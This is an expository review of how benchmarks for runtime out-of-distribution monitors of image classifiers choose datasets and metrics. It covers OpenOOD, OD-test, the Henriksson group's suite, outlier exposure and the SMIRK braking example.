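# Benchmarking frameworks for runtime monitors of deep networks: how out-of-distribution datasets and metrics have been chosen

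## What a runtime monitor does and how one is scored

A runtime monitor runs alongside a trained neural network and accepts or rejects its predictions one at a time while the system is in use. Some papers call it a supervisor or a safety monitor. Monitors matter most where a machine acts on a network's interpretation of a camera image. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones as typical cases. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several benchmarks, which are fixed procedures for testing, scoring and comparing monitors. These benchmarks differ on basic points, including what a monitor should reject.

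A classifier, the kind of network in most of this work, assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. As Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) point out in *Outside the Box*, it cannot answer "do not know". Its confidence score is a poor substitute. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its confidence averaged 91%. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and around 4,000 of them got a confidence between 0.95 and 1. Nobody labels the inputs during operation, so a monitor cannot check the classifier's answers against correct ones. It has to rely on indirect signs, usually that the input looks unlike the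 training data. Researchers call data from the same source as the training set in-distribution (ID) and other data out-of-distribution (OOD).

### A braking system with a monitor

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built it to develop and publish a complete safety argument, which they present in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. A monitor then checks whether the input resembles the training data, with help from a few hand-written rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians detected in the air. The car brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian and the monitor accepts the detection.

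A fallback action is what the system does after a rejection. SMIRK's is to leave the brakes off and the driver in control. Complex vision systems usually hand control to a human or brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues note that both can be dangerous, because a human may react too slowly and a sudden stop on a highway may cause a crash.

The monitor in SMIRK can make two kinds of error, both potentially fatal, so rejecting inputs freely is not the cautious option. If it accepts a traffic cone that the network took for a pedestrian, the car brakes for no reason. Borg and colleagues rate the severity of that hazard as high and the driver's chance of counteracting it as very low. If the monitor rejects a real pedestrian, the car does not brake, which is more severe, although the driver can step in. The design also follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after one mistaken rejection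 the monitor rejects the same pedestrian in every later frame.

### Five monitors that recur in the benchmarks

Most monitors compute an alarm score s(x) for each input x and reject the prediction when s(x) reaches a rejection threshold λ. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) sorts monitors by whether they compute the score from the network's outputs, the intermediate values in its hidden layers, or its inputs.

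Maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, reads the outputs. The last layer of a classifier gives a raw number f_i(x) for each class i, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T), with T = 1

The monitor rejects an input when the largest share is low. This works better than the 91% figure suggests because only relative confidence matters. Confidence on OOD images can be high but still usually lower than on ID images.

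ODIN, introduced by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, also reads the outputs but adds two steps. It raises the "temperature" T, to as much as 1,000, and shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that increases the largest share. The shift tends to affect ID images more strongly, which widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the ID images, the percentage of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% for the baseline to 4.3%.

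Two of the recurring monitors read internal values. The Mahalanobis monitor of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, records the average hidden-layer values μ_c of the training images in each class c, along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the values vary together. Its alarm score is the squared distance from the new image's hidden values h(x) to the nearest class average:

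s(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Outside-the-Box, from Henzinger and colleagues, is cruder and needs less computation. For each class, it stores the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a late layer took on correctly classified training images. In a toy example with two neurons, the box for one class is [0, 0.04] by [0.27, 0.39]. If the network predicts that class, the monitor accepts an input with neuron values (0.02, 0.30) and rejects one with (0.10, 0.30). A class may have several boxes, one per cluster of training images, and enlarging the boxes serves the same purpose as moving the threshold. A single box ignores how neurons vary together, so it accepts a combination of values that never occurred in training as long as each value is within its own range. The Mahalanobis score uses a covariance matrix to catch such cases.

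SMIRK uses autoencoder reconstruction, which monitors the network's inputs. An autoencoder is a second network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the alarm score. The method is easy to add because it needs no access to the monitored network. But Ferreira and colleagues warn in their survey that two networks trained on the same data may not learn the same features. The autoencoder may rebuild an image well even when the monitored network gets it wrong.

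### What counts as out-of-distribution

In practice, ID data means the test split of the dataset that the training images came from. OOD is harder to define. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) counts foxes and houses as OOD for a network trained on cats and dogs, along with dog breeds missing from the training set. Valdenegro-Toro also separates near OOD data, which is close to the training set and difficult to detect, from far OOD data, which is very easy to detect. For CIFAR-10, a common near set is CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other classes) and a common far set is MNIST (handwritten digits).

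The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues distinguishes five kinds of OOD data. The last column below matters for scoring.

| Kind | What it is | Example | Can the network still be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The true class is not among those the network can output | A photograph of a dog shown to a traffic-sign classifier | No |
| Covariate shift | The appearance changes, the class does not | Snow, fog, rotation, a change in brightness | Yes |
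| Noise | A small sensor fault or interference degrades the image | Grainy pixels | Yes |
| Anomaly | A severe sensor fault destroys the content | An all-black image | No, there is nothing left to classify |
| Adversarial input | Someone alters an ID image slightly to make the network fail with high confidence | Pixel changes computed from the network's own gradients | Yes, if the attack fails |

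The categories are loosely defined. The benchmark classes images with many shifted pixels as anomalies, whereas the later survey by Ferreira and colleagues classes shifted pixels, sensor noise, fog and snow all as covariate shift. Two benchmarks that report results for "covariate shift" can therefore be using rather different images.

### Outcomes and metrics

Once the threshold is fixed, each prediction falls into one of four groups. A "positive" here is an input that the monitor should reject, so a true positive (TP) is a correct rejection and a false positive (FP) is an unnecessary one. A true negative (TN) is a correct acceptance, and a false negative (FN) is an input that the monitor accepted but should have rejected.

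Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, and the monitor should reject the OOD images and accept the ID images. It rejects 900 of the OOD images and 50 of the ID images, so TP = 900, FN = 100, FP = 50 and TN = 950.

| Metric | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.05 |
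| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 900 / 950 = 0.947 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 850,000 / 998,749 = 0.85 |
| AUROC | Probability that s(positive) > s(negative) for a random pair | Needs the scores |
| FPR95 | FPR at the threshold where TPR = 0.95 | Needs the scores |

MCC runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). Ferreira and colleagues prefer it to accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, because a monitor can have high accuracy without rejecting anything. If 80% of the test images are ID, a monitor that accepts every image is 80% accurate. Prevalence, the share of the test data that the monitor should reject, affects MCC and precision but not TPR and FPR.

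AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Because AUROC covers every threshold, researchers can use it to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. Engineers who deploy a monitor in a car still need another way to set the threshold, even if the monitor has a good AUROC.

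Papers differ on which class they treat as positive when they report FPR95. Liang and colleagues treat ID images as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the monitor accepts 95% of ID images. The monitor in the example accepts 95% of ID images and 100 of the 1,000 OOD images, so they would report an FPR95 of 10%. If OOD images are the positives, FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected when the monitor rejects 95% of OOD images. The example doesn't give enough information to calculate this, because the threshold would have to drop until the monitor rejected another 50 OOD images, and the number of ID images it would then reject depends on the scores. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

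### The choices behind every benchmark

Anyone who builds a benchmark for monitors has to settle five matters, and each can change which monitor comes out ahead.

1. The source of the data. Liang and colleagues took their OOD images from other public collections and from random noise. Henzinger and colleagues trained on some classes of a dataset and kept others back as novelties. Ferreira and colleagues generated most of their OOD data by transforming ID images.

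2. The split between tuning and testing. ODIN has a temperature and a perturbation size to set. Liang and colleagues set them on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, then tested on the rest of that same dataset. Ferreira and colleagues tuned their monitors on ID data alone.

3. The network and the monitor under test. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and one set of OOD images, ODIN let through 4.3% of the OOD images on a DenseNet and 23.4% on a Wide ResNet, two common network designs. The version of the monitor matters as much. Lee and colleagues used photographs of house numbers as OOD data and set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. The bare Mahalanobis score caught 54.5% of the house numbers, well behind ODIN's 86.6%. With a pixel shift like ODIN's and scores from several layers combined, it caught 96.4%.

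4. The definition of a correct alarm. Suppose a network reads a stop sign correctly through fog and the monitor rejects the reading. A benchmark that asks for OOD detection counts a true positive; one that counts the network's errors instead, as some researchers propose, records a false alarm.

5. The metrics. AUROC is the most common choice in OOD detection, according to Valdenegro-Toro. A benchmark that reports precision or MCC also has to fix a threshold for every monitor, including those whose inventors gave no rule that suits the test. Ferreira and colleagues set ODIN's at the lowest confidence it produced on the training data, so their results for ODIN are partly results for that rule.

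## The view that monitors need a common suite of test cases and metrics

Results from different papers are hard to compare because every benchmark builder settles these five matters differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) charts the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and finds no consistent pattern. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds that some papers report results only on datasets where their method does well. Even papers that share a dataset may prepare the images differently. So if one paper reports an AUROC of 0.95 and another 0.93, a reader can't tell which monitor is better.

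Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, proposed a common set of test cases and metrics for monitors in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. They want a monitor to hand control to conventional software, without machine learning, whenever the input does not resemble the training data. Safety certification requires a convincing argument that this arrangement works. They argue that without a structured test, nobody can tell which monitor is most suitable, or whether any is promising.

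### Six test cases

Their suite has four dataset combinations. Both driving datasets come with two kinds of OOD data, which makes six test cases.

| ID data | OOD data | Training images | ID test images | OOD test images | Did they run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
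| Simulated highway in sunshine | The same highway in fog | 7,629 | 788 | 787 | Yes |
| Simulated highway in sunshine | Simulated city streets | 7,629 | 788 | 488 | Yes |
| Real driving, dry daylight | Night | 120,000 | 127,500 | 75,000 | No |
| Real driving, dry daylight | Rain | 120,000 | 127,500 | 60,000 | No |

The suite also requires every monitor in a test case to work with the same network and have access to the same internal values, though the network may change between cases. This matters because the choice of network can greatly affect a monitor's results, as it did when ODIN was tested on a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet.

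### Four plots and seven metrics

The suite can test any monitor that gives one alarm score per image. Henriksson and colleagues ask for four plots. Three of them evaluate the monitor purely as a detector: the ROC curve, the precision-recall curve (more informative when the ID and OOD sets differ in size) and the distributions of alarm scores for the two sets.

The fourth, the risk-coverage curve, brings in the network's own mistakes. For each threshold λ it plots two quantities:

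coverage(λ) = accepted images / all test images

risk(λ) = accepted images that the network gets wrong / accepted images

Every accepted OOD image counts as wrong, since its true class is not supposed to be among the network's classes. In the CIFAR-10 case, the network is 91.9% accurate on ID images. If the monitor accepts everything, coverage is 1 and 9,190 of the 20,000 predictions are right, so the risk is 54%. A monitor that rejected all the OOD images and nothing else would reduce the risk to 8.1% at a coverage of 0.5.

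Seven metrics condense the plots. The last three columns give the results for the three cases that the researchers ran.

| Metric | Definition | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | Highway / fog | Highway / city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Area under the ROC curve | 0.857 | 1 | 1 |
| AUPRC | Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.836 | 1 | 1 |
| TPR05 | True positive rate where the false positive rate is 5% | 0.284 | 1 | 1 |
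| P95 | Precision where recall is 95% | 0.623 | 1 | 1 |
| FNR95 | Share of OOD images accepted when the monitor rejects 95% of ID images | 0.0022 | 0 | 0 |
| CBPL (coverage breakpoint at performance level) | Coverage at which accuracy on accepted images returns to the network's accuracy on ID data | 0.2264 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| CBFAD (coverage breakpoint at full anomaly detection) | Coverage at which the monitor has rejected every OOD image | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

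For CIFAR-10, the monitor was maximum softmax probability on a VGG16 network. It does less well on the other metrics than its AUROC of 0.857 suggests. At a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of ID images, it catches only 28% of OOD images. To catch 95% of them, it has to reject about 57% of ID images. The CBPL of 0.2264 means that the monitor restores the network's original accuracy only by cutting the accepted images to 4,528 of 20,000. About 4,160 of those predictions are right, fewer than half of the 9,190 that the network would have got right without the monitor. The risk-coverage curve also shows that the network is wrong on some of the images it is most confident about.

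The driving cases used a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic relative of the autoencoder in SMIRK. It gives high alarm scores to images that are improbable given the training data. These scores separated both fog and city streets perfectly from the sunny highway. City streets were the harder case, since their plotted scores were closer to the highway's, but AUROC is the same for both. Henriksson and colleagues cite this as a reason to report more than one measure. The perfect separation also suggests that the two cases are too easy to rank good monitors. CBPL does not apply because these tests had no classifier.

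The paper gives good reasons for comparing monitors under equal conditions, but it doesn't contain such a comparison, since no two monitors ran on the same test case.

### A metric that follows the data mix

CBFAD is less informative than it looks. It is the product of two numbers: the share of ID images that the monitor still accepts once it rejects every OOD image, and the share of ID images in the test set. With perfect separation the first number is 1, which leaves only the second:

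highway / fog: 788 / (788 + 787) = 0.50

highway / city: 788 / (788 + 488) = 0.62

These are the published values. They depend on how many images the researchers put in each test set, and the harder case scores better because it has fewer OOD images. Adding 300 equally easy city images would lower the score from 0.62 to 0.50 without any change in the monitor. Dividing by the ID share would fix this by giving both cases a score of 1. But a single OOD image with a low alarm score could still reduce the result to 0, which is a serious weakness when the datasets overlap. For example, Tiny ImageNet includes animals and vehicles that belong to CIFAR-10 classes.

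### The group's follow-up studies

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, compared two monitors, maximum softmax probability and OpenMax. OpenMax models the typical outputs for each class and adds an "unknown" class for inputs that fit none of them. They trained VGG16 and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways and tested the monitors after every tenth pass through the training data, with Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. AUROC rose almost in line with the network's accuracy. With DenseNet and the softmax monitor, it rose from 0.824 at 89.8% accuracy to 0.875 at 94.6%. OpenMax had the higher AUROC in five of the six final comparisons.

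Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) extended the earlier study in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, adding ODIN, two Wide ResNets and two more OOD sets (house numbers and random noise). The results were less clear-cut, with OpenMax now doing worse than the softmax monitor on Tiny ImageNet with all four networks. The researchers attribute this to AUROC covering all thresholds, whereas OpenMax was designed for a single one. But that was also true in the earlier study, so differences in training and tuning probably matter too.

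The 2022 study also found that monitors can perform very differently on networks with almost the same accuracy. Among networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. This happened even with the softmax monitor, which has nothing to tune. On random noise, ODIN scored 0.998 with one Wide ResNet and 0.055 with VGG16, because VGG16 responded more strongly to noise than to real photographs. A ranking of monitors on one trained network is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another.

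Both follow-ups changed the suite, and neither used the driving cases. The first also dropped CBFAD because of the overlap between the datasets. The second reported only four metrics, including a new one, Cov10, the coverage at an error rate of 10%. Henriksson and colleagues introduced Cov10 because CBPL penalises accurate networks, whose monitors have to regain a higher accuracy.

Some of the published numbers don't fit their definitions either:

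- Henriksson and colleagues list an FNR95 of 0.72 for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.81. A monitor that missed 72% of OOD images while rejecting 95% of ID images could not have an AUROC above about 0.31. The values make sense if the table's FNR95 and P95 headings are swapped. If the plots have the same mistake, the paper's finding that the most accurate networks miss more OOD images is in doubt.
- For the softmax monitor on a VGG16 network with about 92% accuracy, CBPL is 0.23 in the original paper and 0.46 in the first follow-up, on the same datasets.
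- The 2022 study reports a Cov10 of 56.96% for one monitor on 10,000 ID and 10,000 noise images. That would be 11,392 accepted images, of which 10,253 would have to be right. Only 10,000 images had a right answer.

So even within one group, sharing datasets and metric names did not make results comparable. Shared code would have helped.

### OpenOOD

OpenOOD, a public codebase, largely meets that need. The first version, from Yang and colleagues, has nine benchmarks and 35 methods. One benchmark tests the detection of defects in industrial products, four split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown, and four use separate OOD datasets. Each method ran only once. Version 1.5 focuses on OOD detection, supports 40 methods and repeats the training three times, except on the largest dataset. It includes an evaluator that lets users score their own network with a few lines of code.

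| ID dataset | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes) and its subset ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues used content to separate near out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets from far ones. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on each one. For ImageNet, their finding that near OOD is harder therefore follows partly from how they defined the groups.

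They also cleaned the data more thoroughly than Henriksson's group had, for example by removing 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlap with CIFAR. Developers tune their methods on separate OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test, in line with the principle behind another benchmark, OD-test. In the first version of OpenOOD, by contrast, some of the OOD training images shared classes with the test images.

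The main metric is AUROC, despite criticism of it, and the secondary metrics are AUPR (also called AUPRC) and FPR95. FPR95 values from the two versions are not comparable, because Yang and colleagues treat ID images as the positives, whereas Zhang and colleagues use OOD images.

The table shows AUROC in percent for six of the methods in version 1.5. KNN measures how far an image's hidden-layer values are from those of the nearest training images. ASH removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest before computing a score.

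| Monitor | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4 | 73.9 | 49.7 | 67.5 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

None of these six methods is best on every dataset. ASH does best on ImageNet-1K but badly on CIFAR-10, where KNN leads. On near OOD for ImageNet-1K, KNN does worse than the softmax baseline. The network also matters, since ASH gets much worse on vision transformers.

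These results are the best argument for a common suite because they differ so much from those in the original papers. ODIN easily beat the softmax baseline in its inventors' test, but in OpenOOD it does worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10. The several-layer Mahalanobis monitor, which outperformed ODIN in Lee and colleagues' tests, is the weakest of the six. Zhang and colleagues point out that the inventors of both methods tuned them on data from the test. This may not fully explain the difference, since the networks and OOD datasets also differed.

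The choice of suite can reverse a ranking. On near OOD for ImageNet-1K, KNN beat the softmax baseline by 80.8 to 69.3 in the first version of OpenOOD but lost by 71.1 to 76.0 in version 1.5. Both versions used a ResNet-50, and the main difference was the data. The first version's near set put the softmax baseline at a disadvantage because it included ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to fool that baseline on a ResNet-50. It also included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which count as far OOD in version 1.5.

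Some of the gains came from how the networks were trained rather than from the monitors. AugMix, which adds distorted copies of images to the training data, raised ASH's near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K from 78.2 to 82.2, the best result. Training on known outliers helped mainly when they resembled the test outliers. Outlier Exposure, the best-known method of this type, had the highest near-OOD score on CIFAR-100 (88.3), where its training outliers were similar to Tiny ImageNet. Its far-OOD score there was only 81.4, lower than those of several methods that used no outliers. Zhang and colleagues also timed the methods and found that some were orders of magnitude slower than others, an important drawback for a monitor that has to process camera images in real time.

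### The full-spectrum setting

In the standard setting, all ID test images look like the training images. Version 1.5 adds a "full-spectrum" setting for the two ImageNet benchmarks, where the ID data also include covariate-shifted images. These include blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, pictures in other artistic styles and a newly collected test set. A monitor should accept them because they still show the classes the network was trained on.

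Most methods lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. The softmax baseline fell from 76.0 to 60.8. MOS, which groups the classes into broader categories, dropped the least, from 72.9 to 66.2. Many detectors evidently react to unusual appearance as well as to unknown classes.

Zhang and colleagues consider this a fault because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and a monitor that rejects it wastes the network's ability to classify such images. But the network often misclassifies them. Its accuracy falls from 76.2% on the standard test images to 54.4% in the full-spectrum setting, so some of the supposed false alarms would have stopped real errors. The paper formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. Heavily corrupted photographs would seem to meet this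 definition, so the rule also fits poorly with it.

The two suites treat fog differently. Henriksson's group counts a foggy highway as OOD, so a monitor has to reject it. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting, a monitor should accept a foggy image if the fog leaves the class unchanged. A monitor that is perfect in one suite can therefore fail in the other, and standardising the test doesn't settle which behaviour is right for a particular vehicle.

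### How researchers use OpenOOD in 2026, and what it leaves out

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public page with six leaderboards, four for the standard setting and two for the full-spectrum one. As of January 2026, its latest news item was its June 2023 launch, but researchers still use the datasets and code. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) test a new method, FOLD, on OpenOOD's near and far sets with its usual networks. They report average improvements of 1.63% in AUROC and 2.30% in FPR95 over earlier methods. *RankOOD* (2026) has a similar format, with 35 baselines, separate near and far results and the same two metrics.

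Gains this small would mean little if each paper chose its own data, and even on a common suite they need careful interpretation. In OpenOOD's near-OOD results for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation over three training runs is 0.25 points for the softmax baseline, but 1.85 for ODIN and 2.40 for the one-layer Mahalanobis monitor. Park and colleagues use a single pretrained network for ImageNet-1K, so their results there do not measure how much the ranking would change with another training run.

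A fixed suite also has limited value for an engineer with a different network and different data. For this situation, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) present *Monitizer*, a tool that takes the user's network and ID data, generates distorted images, tunes up to 19 monitors towards a stated goal and compares them. A goal might be to catch as many blurred images as possible while still accepting at least 70% of ID images. On a network trained on MNIST, the GradNorm monitor had the best AUROC on noisy images (0.89) but an AUROC of 0 on images with inverted colours. An average over both would hide a failure that could rule the monitor out for a particular camera. Azeem and colleagues say that OpenOOD lacks both generated OOD images and hyperparameter tuning, but version 1.5 does include tuning, through an automatic search for the settings with the best AUROC on validation data.

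OpenOOD version 1.5 has no road-scene benchmark and no generative monitors, such as the variational autoencoder that Henriksson's group tried on driving scenes. Its three metrics also ignore the network's errors on ID images, which the risk-coverage curve takes into account. The developers of SMIRK could use OpenOOD to find candidate monitors, but they would still have to test them on their own images of pedestrians and traffic cones.

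## The view that test outliers must differ from tuning outliers

OpenOOD version 1.5 excludes the classes used for tuning from the test. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, call for a stricter separation. In their benchmark, OD-test, the test outliers (OOD images) come from a different dataset than the tuning outliers.

Proponents of this view argue that nobody can collect examples of every kind of input a deployed network might receive. A monitor tuned to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from handwritten digits may only have learned to recognise digits. Testing it on more digits would not reveal this, but testing it on pictures of clothing might.

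### How OD-test works

Each run needs a source dataset (the ID data), a set of tuning outliers and a set of target outliers. For example, the source could be CIFAR-10 and the monitor could be a threshold on the maximum softmax probability.

1. Train a classifier on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The monitor now has one free setting, its threshold.
2. Choose a tuning dataset, such as Tiny ImageNet. Find the threshold that best separates its images from CIFAR-10 images held back from training.
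3. Choose a target dataset, such as MNIST. Without changing the threshold, measure how well it separates MNIST from the CIFAR-10 test images.
4. Repeat step 3 with every other target dataset, then go back to step 2 with a new tuning dataset. The final score is the average over all runs.

The only metric is accuracy, with equal weight on ID and OOD images:

accuracy = ½ × (share of ID images accepted) + ½ × (share of OOD images rejected)

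Even a single threshold can fail in step 3. If most tuning outliers get a confidence below 0.6, the best threshold might be 0.7. The monitor would then accept target outliers with a confidence of 0.8, even if nearly all ID images are above 0.95 and a higher threshold would have rejected those outliers.

Shafaei and colleagues used six source datasets and nine outlier datasets, two of which were random noise. Excluding each source as its own outlier leaves 48 possible pairs, of which they ran 46. They compared results from this ordinary two-dataset evaluation with results from 308 triplets. Both counts fit if two sources each had one fewer outlier dataset than the other four: 4 × 8 × 7 + 2 × 7 × 6 = 308. These two were probably CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have nearly the same classes.

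### What the third dataset revealed

The clearest failure was a direct binary classifier, a whole network trained to separate the source from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third. If it accepted nearly all ID images, it rejected only about 36% of the new outliers. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the tuning outliers, the more the two-dataset evaluation overestimated its performance.

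ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but no method averaged more than 78% on them. Comparing an image's pixels with those of the nearest training image worked better on average than the softmax threshold. Most methods also got much worse when the source changed from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has the same number and size of images but ten times as many classes. The variety of the ID data therefore matters as well as the image size.

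### Stronger networks, same sensitivity to tuning

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Shafaei and colleagues trained their classifiers only on the source data, which for STL-10 was 5,000 images. Newer monitors can use features from networks pretrained without labels on very large image collections. Zhang and colleagues added a simple classifier to one such network, DINOv2, and it beat a network of the same size trained on labelled ImageNet images in all their OOD comparisons. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), DINOv2 also outperforms other pretrained networks by a large margin on ImageNet-1K, without fine-tuning.

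*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis score to features from the successor, DINOv3. AUROC averages 0.990 over nine dataset pairs, compared with 0.742 for an older detector based on an image generator. On the hardest pair, AUROC rises from 0.864 with the smallest DINOv3 network to 0.970 with the largest. The score needs no tuning outliers, so it can't overfit to them. But AUROC is not comparable with OD-test's accuracy, and it is hard to guarantee that a network pretrained on so many images has never seen anything like the test outliers.

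Monitors that do need tuning still have the problem that OD-test exposed. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of current monitors on OpenOOD can depend on the tuning outliers. The table shows one of the widest gaps, in AUROC percent, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and MNIST as the test outliers. VRA and PLF reshape the values in a late layer before computing a score.

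| Tuning outliers | KNN (1 setting) | VRA (3 settings) | PLF (7 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 83.0 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial versions of ID images | 83.0 | 73.3 | 76.6 |
| Classes held out from the training data | 82.6 | 76.9 | 78.7 |

KNN hardly changes, while PLF is close to chance after tuning on noise. This fits OD-test's finding that methods with more freedom overfit more.

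### Where OD-test falls short

A single accuracy figure does not show which errors a monitor makes. A monitor that rejects 60% of OOD images and 4% of ID images would score 78% in OD-test, and so would one that rejects 96% and 40%. If only 1% of the images in deployment were OOD, the first would be right 96% of the time and the second 60%.

Shafaei and colleagues chose equal weights so that a monitor could not score well by always guessing the more common class. They leave other weightings to the practitioner, but the tuning step assumes the same 50/50 mix, so an engineer who expects rare outliers would also have to choose the threshold again. Low accuracy can mean either that a monitor failed to separate the target outliers or that it separated them well but needed a different threshold. Reporting AUROC as well would help distinguish the two.

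The datasets also overlap. Shafaei and colleagues recommend outlier datasets with no classes in common, but some of the 308 triplets break this rule. With MNIST as the source, for example, a monitor can be tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, which share most of their classes. Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 overlap too. OD-test counts anything from another source as OOD, so a monitor is penalized for accepting a Tiny ImageNet cat that a CIFAR-10 classifier might label correctly.

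Finally, the only generated outliers in OD-test are uniform and Gaussian noise. It includes no fog, blur or camera faults, so it provides little evidence of how well a monitor would handle them.

### The case for training on outliers

Shafaei and colleagues doubt that a network can learn a reliable "none of these" class from examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, are more optimistic about learning from outliers. Their method fine-tunes a classifier to be unsure about a large, varied collection of them. For image classifiers it minimises

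average of −log f_y(x) over ID images + 0.5 × average of H(x′) over outliers

where f_c(x) is the confidence in class c, y is the correct class, k is the number of classes and

H(x′) = −(1/k) Σ_c log f_c(x′)

The first term is small when the network classifies ID images correctly, and the second is smallest when the network spreads its confidence evenly over the classes. With ten classes, H is 2.30 for an even spread and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. After this training, the ordinary softmax monitor computes the alarm score.

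The table gives the averages over the test outliers, in percent, with outliers as the positives for FPR95.

| ID dataset | FPR95, softmax only | FPR95, with outlier exposure | AUROC, softmax only | AUROC, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

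Hendrycks and colleagues defend outlier exposure by arguing that the test outliers remain unknown. They kept the training outliers separate from the test outliers and used a third group to choose the weight of 0.5. The method can therefore comply with the three-dataset rule, and the remaining disagreement is about whether outlier examples can teach a network anything general. Hendrycks and colleagues' best evidence for general learning is a house-number classifier that became better at detecting emojis and letters after exposure to ordinary photographs.

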